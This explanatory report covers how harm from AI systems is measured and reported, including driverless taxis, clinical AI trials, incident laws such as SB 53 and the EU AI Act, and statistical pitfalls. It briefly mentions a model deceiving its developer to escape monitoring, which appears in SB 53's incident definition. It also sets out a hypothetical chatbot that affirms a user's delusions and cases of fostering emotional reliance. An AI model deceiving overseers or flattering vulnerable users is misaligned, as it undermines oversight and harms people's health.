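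Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by the per-mile rate, 0.0000000109, gives about 275 million miles. The rate of 1.34 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for 2022 would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites *Driving to Safety* for its argument that other measures are needed.

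Waymo's fleet has almost certainly driven more than 275 million miles. It had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June, an average of almost 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have reached 275 million in early July.

However, the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which some of the drivers were not at fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. At its spring pace, Waymo would have reached roughly 360 million miles by early December.

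The national death rate isn't the right benchmark for city taxis either, because it includes freeways and rural roads. If the human death rate on Waymo's streets were half the national one, every mileage requirement above would double. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that a billion miles will be necessary.

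Waymo also keeps changing its software, and Koopman warned in Streetsblog NYC that a big change can bring new problems. Miles driven on an old version are therefore weaker evidence about a new one. To gather 275 million miles on one version at 4 million a week, Waymo would have to use the same software for more than a year. Evidence about deaths will therefore always be partly about software no longer in use, and Waymo has to use other means, such as simulation, to decide whether a new version is safe.

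### Errors in clinics

Medical AI mostly harms people through mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis that leads to the wrong treatment. Patient outcomes depend on both the AI's advice and what clinicians do with it, so a good score on HealthBench isn't enough to predict them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult used an OpenAI model to read what clinicians entered into the patient's record and warn them of possible mistakes. The clinicians made the final decisions. Penda deployed the tool, and staff from both Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper.

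The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Independent doctors then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

However, patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. About a week later, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that pass anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change how many recover within a week. The doctors also judged each visit from its written record, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

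MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, had a main outcome closer to injury, the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear scan and before the next one is due, and some of them are cancers that the screening missed. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI, where software scored each scan for risk and usually only the high-risk scans went to two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*.

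There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but an increase of more than 18% is unlikely. This is within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Screening with AI also found more cancers and greatly reduced the radiologists' reading work. A much longer study would be needed to show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

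### Monitoring medical AI after approval

Few AI products get a trial like MASAI, so regulators depend on reports from ordinary use. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, generally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors report voluntarily. European manufacturers must keep collecting safety data after a device goes on sale and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died.

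These rules work better for a pump that breaks than for software that gives bad advice. When an AI system overlooks a tumour, the radiologist has usually overlooked it too, and the record will show a missed diagnosis rather than a faulty device. Software can also become less accurate without malfunctioning, for example after a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different group of patients. Nobody would notice the decline unless the hospital kept comparing the software's answers with later diagnoses.

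*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the FDA's reports on AI devices. The hundreds of other devices probably made more mistakes than the reports show. The reports also don't include how many patients each device was used on, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. American law doesn't treat certain decision-support tools as medical devices if clinicians can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves, so the reporting rules for devices don't cover those tools.

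### Why a chatbot is harder to measure

A defined exposure, a recorded harm, a comparison group and a duty to report make it possible to measure harm in these fields. Even here, one or two of the four are often weak.

| | Driverless taxis | Clinical AI | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined exposure | Miles, but only Waymo publishes them | Visits or scans in a trial, but rarely in ordinary use | Users and messages, which differ enormously in risk |
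| Recorded harm | Crashes and injuries | Errors, missed cancers | Usually none |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on similar roads | Patients treated without the tool | Only in trials |
| Duty to report | Yes, for crashes | Yes, for approved devices | Newer and narrower |

The greatest difficulty in measuring harm from chatbots is the missing record of that harm. A Waymo car is at the scene when it crashes, but a chatbot can't detect when a person harms themselves after a conversation, and a coroner may never learn that the conversation took place. The Danish psychiatric records document harm and OpenAI's usage data show the number of users, but neither source contains both. Calculating a rate of harm would require linking users' accounts to their health records, with their consent and strong privacy protection.

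Even with such a link, a company would need to know how similar people fare without a chatbot. Waymo has the equivalent data on human drivers, which police had been collecting for decades before the first driverless taxi. Health services record suicides and psychiatric admissions, but those records still rarely show who was using a chatbot.

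## What harm must companies report, and who counts the cases?

A company that runs driverless taxis in the United States must report a serious crash within five days, whoever caused it. Chatbot companies have looser duties. Lawmakers have mostly written rules about disasters or the safeguards a product needs, and these rules often don't cover harm to a single user.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
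|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes |
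| New York companion law | No harm reports | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | Not routinely |

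### California's threshold for an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two require a death or bodily injury, one because someone tampered with or stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the other because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth doesn't require anyone to be harmed, only that a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

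The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The law does not mention mental health, and a chatbot that contributed to a thousand suicides in separate conversations would almost certainly fall outside the definition because the deaths would not occur in a single incident.

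In the act's opening findings, legislators describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but their definitions cover very few of those effects. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state has to review only those from developers. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

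SB 53 also requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The act has no such requirement for self-harm or emotional reliance, so OpenAI's scores on those subjects are voluntary under this law, even if they appear in the same system card as its weapons tests.

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that amendments signed in March aligned the act with California's and gave New York's Department of Financial Services power to write rules. The act's list of details for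 an incident report, quoted by IRMI, matches California's. Officials will hear about emergencies sooner, but the new deadline doesn't require companies to report harms that the definition leaves out.

### Counting referrals instead of injuries

California's other law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

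The definition may include ChatGPT because the final wording covers chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of how companies advertise them. It exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people also confide in ChatGPT. A California Legislature analysis of the bill, however, contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai.

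From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. This will give the public a regular number from every covered company, which voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's have not done. But the number measures how often a safeguard is used and is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 conversations in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. One recognises 90% of them and issues 9,000 referrals, while the other recognises 40% and issues 4,000. The second operator misses more users in danger, but its lower count would make it appear to have fewer of them.

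The report also can't include the number of users, because the law limits it to the referral count and a description of the operator's protocols. Anyone calculating a rate would have to get the number of users elsewhere. One person might also account for dozens of referrals.

Legislators had considered requiring more useful counts. An earlier version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to count how often users showed suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself, which could indicate a failure by the product. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law requires neither the counts nor the audits. Operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they no longer have to report that measurement. People injured by a violation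 can sue for damages.

New York's companion law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to AI. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Neither requirement obliges a company to count anything or report injuries to the state, so the attorney general would have to learn of a failure from a complaint, a lawsuit or the press. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* adds that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or specify what efforts are reasonable beyond a referral. A company that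 missed every indirect hint could therefore still argue that it had complied.

### One injured person is enough in Europe

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

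However, the act's general reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not cover ordinary chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In practice, incident reporting will therefore not start before those dates.

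A separate duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including the models behind the big chatbots. Since August 2025, these developers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

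The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets the deadlines. A signatory has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. This harm may be mental or physical, so a psychotic episode could qualify even without bodily injury. Of the reporting rules compared here, only this one clearly covers such a case.

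The hard part is finding cases and deciding whether the model contributed. The code expects signatories to look beyond their own logs, including at police and media reports, social media and incident databases. The developer must then judge whether its model was reasonably likely to have played a part. Driverless car companies don't have to make that judgment about crashes, because their reporting rule depends on timing, not cause. A similar rule for chatbots might cover any known suicide by someone who had discussed suicide with the chatbot in the previous month. Many reports would describe deaths the chatbot did nothing to cause, but regulators could study them with a comparison group instead of relying on each company's judgment of its own product.

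### Assessments that deployers must make

Besides incident reports, which come after someone is hurt, the AI Act requires some deployers to assess possible harm beforehand, through a fundamental rights impact assessment. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, these deployers must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it could affect, what specific harm might follow, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the national authority of the results. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database.

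In principle, this is the right question for a deployer, who knows the setting in a way the developer can't. A hospital that adopts triage software, for example, would have to think about patients who speak little of the local language. But the deployer can complete the assessment from documents and informed guesses, without measuring what happens to anyone. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so it won't cover most chatbots. The start date has been moved to December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

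New York City's Local Law 144, an older rule, gives some idea of what to expect. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18, fewer than 5%, had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

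The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide that a tool doesn't influence hiring enough to count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the rule. Hiring bias is different from injury, but the same problem would arise with any assessment that deployers can decide they don't need. Requiring them to publish a short statement of why they consider themselves exempt would at least show where assessments are missing.

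### The FTC's demands for records

American regulators can also demand information that no reporting law covers. On 10 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor" their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic did not receive one.

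The questions covered testing before and after deployment, what the companies did about the harm they found, and how they made money from engagement. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason not to look too closely at emotional reliance. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave companies 45 days to answer. It also demanded monthly complaint statistics by topic and age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Complaints miss anyone who doesn't realise that a chatbot has harmed them, which Anthropic's disempowerment study suggests is common. Still, monthly figures from several companies could show a sudden rise in complaints after a product change.

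The FTC's inquiry covers mental health. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had urged a study of how companion chatbots might affect young people's social relationships, mental health and well-being. The FTC used a power meant for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It can publish what it learns, but companies send their answers to the FTC, not the public. The order is also a one-off, so it doesn't create a continuing duty to count cases of harm.

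The agency's 2026 investigation is more adversarial. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms and demanded documents about recent safety incidents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) also covered the demands. The companies have more at stake than in the 2025 study because the FTC could bring a case if it found unfair or deceptive practices. However, because security failures prompted the inquiry, it may reveal little about users' health.

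### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They are also to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

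The agreement originally had no dates, but the companies accepted some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

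Outside auditors at six of the largest AI companies would be a real change from companies evaluating themselves, even without a legal penalty for missing the deadlines. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The bigger limit for human-impact assessment is what the auditors will examine. The accord's examples are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. A company could add self-harm or delusions, but it doesn't have to. Auditors will also check whether the controls work as intended. A company with no system for detecting users who are losing touch with reality could pass, since there would be no such control to check. Character Technologies and Snap, which received the FTC's 2025 orders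 about companion chatbots, have not signed the accord.

### Databases built from the news

Because so few official reports are public, researchers often use two independent collections. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, usually as links to news articles. If editors decide that an article describes an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, they either open a new numbered incident or add the article to an existing one, so an incident with 50 articles counts once. The database holds well over a thousand incidents, ranging from car crashes to faked videos.

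The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It scans news from around the world, uses language models to pick out relevant stories, and groups articles about the same event. The monitor also collects "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, so its totals are not comparable with a count of injuries. It covers far more stories than volunteer editors could, but it also misclassifies more of them.

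Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI might have been doing more harm, but it might equally be that more people used AI or that journalists had become more interested in it. If AI contributed to 10,000 injuries in each of two years, and the press covered 1% of them in the first year and 3% in the second, a database that captured every news story would record 100 injuries in the first year and 300 in the second. A single lawsuit can also raise the count by prompting reporters to look for other families with the same story.

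The 233 incidents covered every kind of AI worldwide, yet the search of Danish psychiatric records alone found 38 cases, probably none of which had appeared in a newspaper. The databases help reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and they preserve details that an anonymised total omits. They can't show how common a harm is or whether it is increasing.

### One case under every scheme

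Suppose Dana talks to a popular general-purpose chatbot every night for six weeks. She has begun to suspect that her colleagues are poisoning her, and the chatbot agrees more firmly each time. She stops eating at work, then eats almost nothing, and spends three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. In a second version, she also tells the chatbot that she is thinking about suicide, and later kills herself. The table assumes that each scheme applies where she lives and that the chatbot counts as a companion under the state laws.

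| Scheme | Dana goes to hospital with delusions | Dana mentions suicide and later dies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Almost certainly not recorded | Almost certainly not recorded |
| California SB 243 | Not recorded | Counts any referral to a helpline, but not the death |
| New York companion law | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | Not recorded | Not recorded |
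| EU duty for general-purpose models | Reportable if the developer finds out and suspects a link | Same, with a shorter deadline |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Not required | Not required |
| FTC demands | Only if a complaint or internal record falls within the request | Same |
| White House Accord | No duty to record it | No duty to record it |
| AI Incident Database | Only if someone submits a public account | Same, but press coverage is likelier |
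| OECD monitor | Only if the news covers it | Same, but press coverage is likelier |

The European duty for general-purpose models is the only one that could require a company to report what happened to Dana herself, and only if the company found out. In its logs, the company would see that a user believed she was being poisoned and then stopped writing for three weeks, but it would see the same thing if she had lost interest in the chatbot.

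Her psychiatrist would know much more. The hospital notes might record both the delusions and the nightly conversations, but none of these schemes requires a doctor to tell the developer or a regulator, and medical confidentiality would usually prevent the psychiatrist from naming her to the company. An anonymous reporting channel for clinicians, like those health agencies run for side effects of medicines, would record cases like hers even when nobody has died and no newspaper has covered them.

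## Why is harm to people hard to measure across millions of users?

A reporting channel for clinicians would collect cases like Dana's, but it would not show how common they are or how many would have happened without a chatbot. A company with hundreds of millions of users has enough people to study, but it usually lacks reliable counts, a fair comparison group and any record of what happened to those users.

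### Most alarms about rare events are false

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania relies on software that detects those users. The software's accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of other users it doesn't flag).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be excellent for software that judges a person's state of mind from text. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

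| | Users with signs | Users without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 999 | 1,664 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 998,301 | 998,336 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 40% of the detector's flags are correct. It wrongly flags just one in 1,000 users without signs, but there are more than 1,400 such users for every real case. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if a disease affects one person in 10,000.

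A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence would publish 0.166%, more than twice the true figure. It can correct for the detector's errors with a standard formula:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.07% again. But the company has to know the specificity extremely well, because an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make a published estimate badly wrong. If the specificity were really 99.95%, the same 1,664 flags would imply a prevalence of 0.123%, and if it were 99.85%, they would imply 0.017%.

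The best remedy is for clinicians to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. A sample of 400 would show the share of correct flags to within about 5 percentage points, so the company would know that its detector had found between about 585 and 745 real cases per million users. Missed cases are much harder to count. A reviewer checking unflagged users at random would have to check about 28,500, on average, to find one. Reviewers can save time by checking users whose scores fell just below the threshold, but they would probably miss someone like the Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours.

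A second detector can also recheck the flags. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 632 of the real cases and only one false alarm. In practice the two would make many of the same mistakes, because both could wrongly flag a novelist's draft or a worried question about a friend.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the company does after flagging someone. Showing a helpline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm, but calling the police about them would be intolerable.

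### Distress can come before the chatbot

People who are already in distress may seek out chatbots, and this alone can make a harmless product look dangerous. Even a perfect count of distressed users therefore wouldn't show how the chatbot had affected them.

Suppose that 2% of a country's adults are in serious distress, and that 50 in 10,000 of them enter a psychiatric hospital each year, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The national rate is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.98 per 10,000. Suppose also that distressed people make up 4% of heavy chatbot users, because someone who can't sleep at 3 a.m. has few people to talk to. The rate among heavy users is then 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 1, or 2.96 per 10,000, which is 49% higher than the national rate even though the chatbot has harmed nobody. If the company concluded that the chatbot caused the difference, studying more users would make it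 more confident in that mistake, because distressed people would still be overrepresented among heavy users.

The simplest remedy is to compare the observed rate with the rate expected among similar people who don't use the chatbot. Matching people by age and sex isn't enough. For a fair comparison in the example, the researchers would also need to know who was already in distress before signing up, which chat logs seldom show.

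If 900 million people died by suicide at the American rate of about one in 6,800 a year, there would be roughly 2,500 such deaths a week without AI playing any part. The true figure for ChatGPT's users will differ, because they live in many countries and their ages don't match the American population's. But some people will inevitably die soon after using a product this popular, so a list of such deaths can't show that the product raised the rate. The absence of a visible rise can't show that the product is safe either. A 1% increase would mean about 1,300 more deaths a year, and nobody knows the expected number of deaths precisely enough to notice it.

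A transcript can still be strong evidence about a single death, for instance if it shows that the chatbot encouraged it. Courts and coroners can weigh that evidence without knowing how often such deaths occur among users.

### A trial with 785,000 people in each group

Random assignment solves the problem of who seeks out chatbots, but rare outcomes require enormous trials. Suppose that a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some serious harm from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per 10,000 people. The number of people needed in each group is

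n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00015. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of a harmless product would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 785,000 people in each group, or 1.57 million altogether.

Even with that many people, there would be only about 79 cases in one group and 118 in the other. If the chatbot raised the rate by 25% instead of 50%, the trial would need about 2.8 million people in each group. The larger of the month-long trials of chatbots and wellbeing described earlier had 2,028 participants in total.

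Researchers can shrink the trial by recruiting people at higher risk. If the harm normally affects 1% of the participants and the chatbot raises that to 1.5%, about 7,750 people in each group are enough. However, giving high-risk people a product to see whether it injures them would be unethical. An ethics committee might allow researchers to compare the current product with a version they expect to be safer.

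A big chatbot company has enough users for a study of 1.57 million people, which is 0.17% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Software companies often release a change to some users before others. If the company chooses at random who gets the new version first, the users still waiting for it form a comparison group. A shorter delay would require more people. If the delay were three months instead of a year, only a quarter as many cases would occur, so each group would need about 3.1 million people.

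Companies sometimes introduce changes country by country, and comparing those countries is a less reliable but still useful way to measure harm. Suppose psychiatric admissions rise from 40 to 46 per 100,000 users in a country that gets a new version, and from 38 to 42 in one that keeps the old version. The increases are 6 and 4, so the estimated effect of the new version is 2 more admissions per 100,000 users. This assumes that admissions would otherwise have risen equally in both countries. A wave of layoffs in one of them would make the comparison unreliable.

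A staggered release compares two versions of a chatbot with each other rather than with no chatbot, so it will show no difference if both versions harm people equally. It is still a good test for a company deciding whether to release the change to everyone.

The comparison would still require data on which users had gone to hospital. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, could match consenting users' accounts with their health records and publish only the totals for each version. The company wouldn't learn anyone's diagnosis, and the health service wouldn't see anyone's conversations. If one person in ten agreed, the company would have to invite 15.7 million people to enrol 1.57 million.

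Users who agreed to share their health records might be healthier than those who refused. If the company randomly assigned versions of its AI among those who agreed, the comparison would be fair for that group but might not hold for everyone else. Health records also leave out anyone who never sought treatment.

### What developers cannot see

Most companies that want to study harm have to start with conversations, which seldom show what people do afterwards. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, which hide harm that builds up over several conversations. The researchers worry that people who act on distorted beliefs can end up in situations that reflect those distortions instead of their own values. Some transcripts were long enough to show repeated reliance on Claude. In one group of conversations, each with 50 or 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote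 users' romantic messages word for word and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. If those users had opened a new conversation for each message, each transcript might have looked like minor help.

Companies can reduce this problem by counting patterns per account over several months. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations, so the method is technically possible. But a record of someone's mental state over months is far more sensitive than a record of one conversation, and a leak would do more damage. Companies could also ask a random sample of consenting users, a week or a month after a conversation, what they did afterward and whether they regret it, though the people who fared worst may be the least likely to answer.

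A developer sees even less when a customer runs its model. An extreme case is the missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations in the war between the United States and Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, mentions a "reported link" between Anthropic and the strike and says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know how the military had used the company's system.

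Bloomberg's original report, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026), quotes Amodei as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but does not prove any link between Claude and the school strike. It reports that US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a platform that draws on Claude and other AI tools, in its operations against Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) described a system that uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets.

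Journalists' sources also disagree about the cause. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but unless reviewers with outdated information compared new images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. O'Connor cites other reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since people can rely too heavily on software that repeats an old mistake. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

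Amodei told Bloomberg he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web pointed out that he couldn't know that without knowing how the military had used the model. The pace of the campaign is also a reason for doubt, since American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams presumably worked at once, so reviewers may have had longer than that for each target. Judging whether human approval was a real check would require records of what the software displayed and how long each reviewer spent on it.

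Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can't monitor its models or shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a legal interest in making this argument, because the government was accusing it of interfering in military operations. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon can test models before using them. Such tests may find faults in a model, but they can't show what happens when a hurried officer combines its output with an old map.

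The remedy is for the deployer to keep detailed records and let independent investigators with security clearance examine them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A developer could require buyers to provide a summary of incidents as a condition of sale, but one supplier has little leverage over a military customer. In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A legal duty on every supplier and deployer would be harder to avoid.

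Civilian deployers have less reason than military ones to withhold data on harm. A clinic or companion app could send the developer of its AI model monthly counts of injuries and complaints without revealing secrets or naming anyone. Unless deployers are required to report these counts, developers will mostly learn about their customers' mistakes from the news.

### When simulations and judges stand in for people

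Behaviour tests avoid the problem of missing records because researchers control the whole conversation, but they may not measure what they are supposed to measure. A bad score is evidence of harm only if the simulated users resemble real ones, the judge grades correctly, and the graded behaviour affects people.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and journals on machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% came with any statistical testing of the benchmark itself, and 21.7% didn't define what they claimed to measure. Vague definitions are especially damaging when the subject is flattery or emotional dependence, because reasonable people disagree about when warmth becomes manipulation.

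Even a fairly accurate judge can understate progress when failures are rare. Suppose a judge misses 20% of bad replies and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. If 2% of a model's replies are bad, the judge will report a failure rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or 2.58%. If the next model halves the true rate to 1%, the judge will report 1.79%. The reported rate falls by only 31%, because more than half of the failures reported for the new model are false alarms.

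Developers can measure a judge's errors against clinicians' verdicts, but the clinicians in OpenAI's 2025 review agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply has a right verdict and clinicians err independently, two clinicians who are each right 85% of the time will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the replies, which is within the range OpenAI found. A majority vote of three such clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 97%.

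Larger panels are therefore a cheap improvement when clinicians make occasional mistakes. They help much less when clinicians disagree on principle, for example about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal person or direct them to a helpline at once. Developers should then publish how the votes split, because a single verdict would hide a real medical disagreement.

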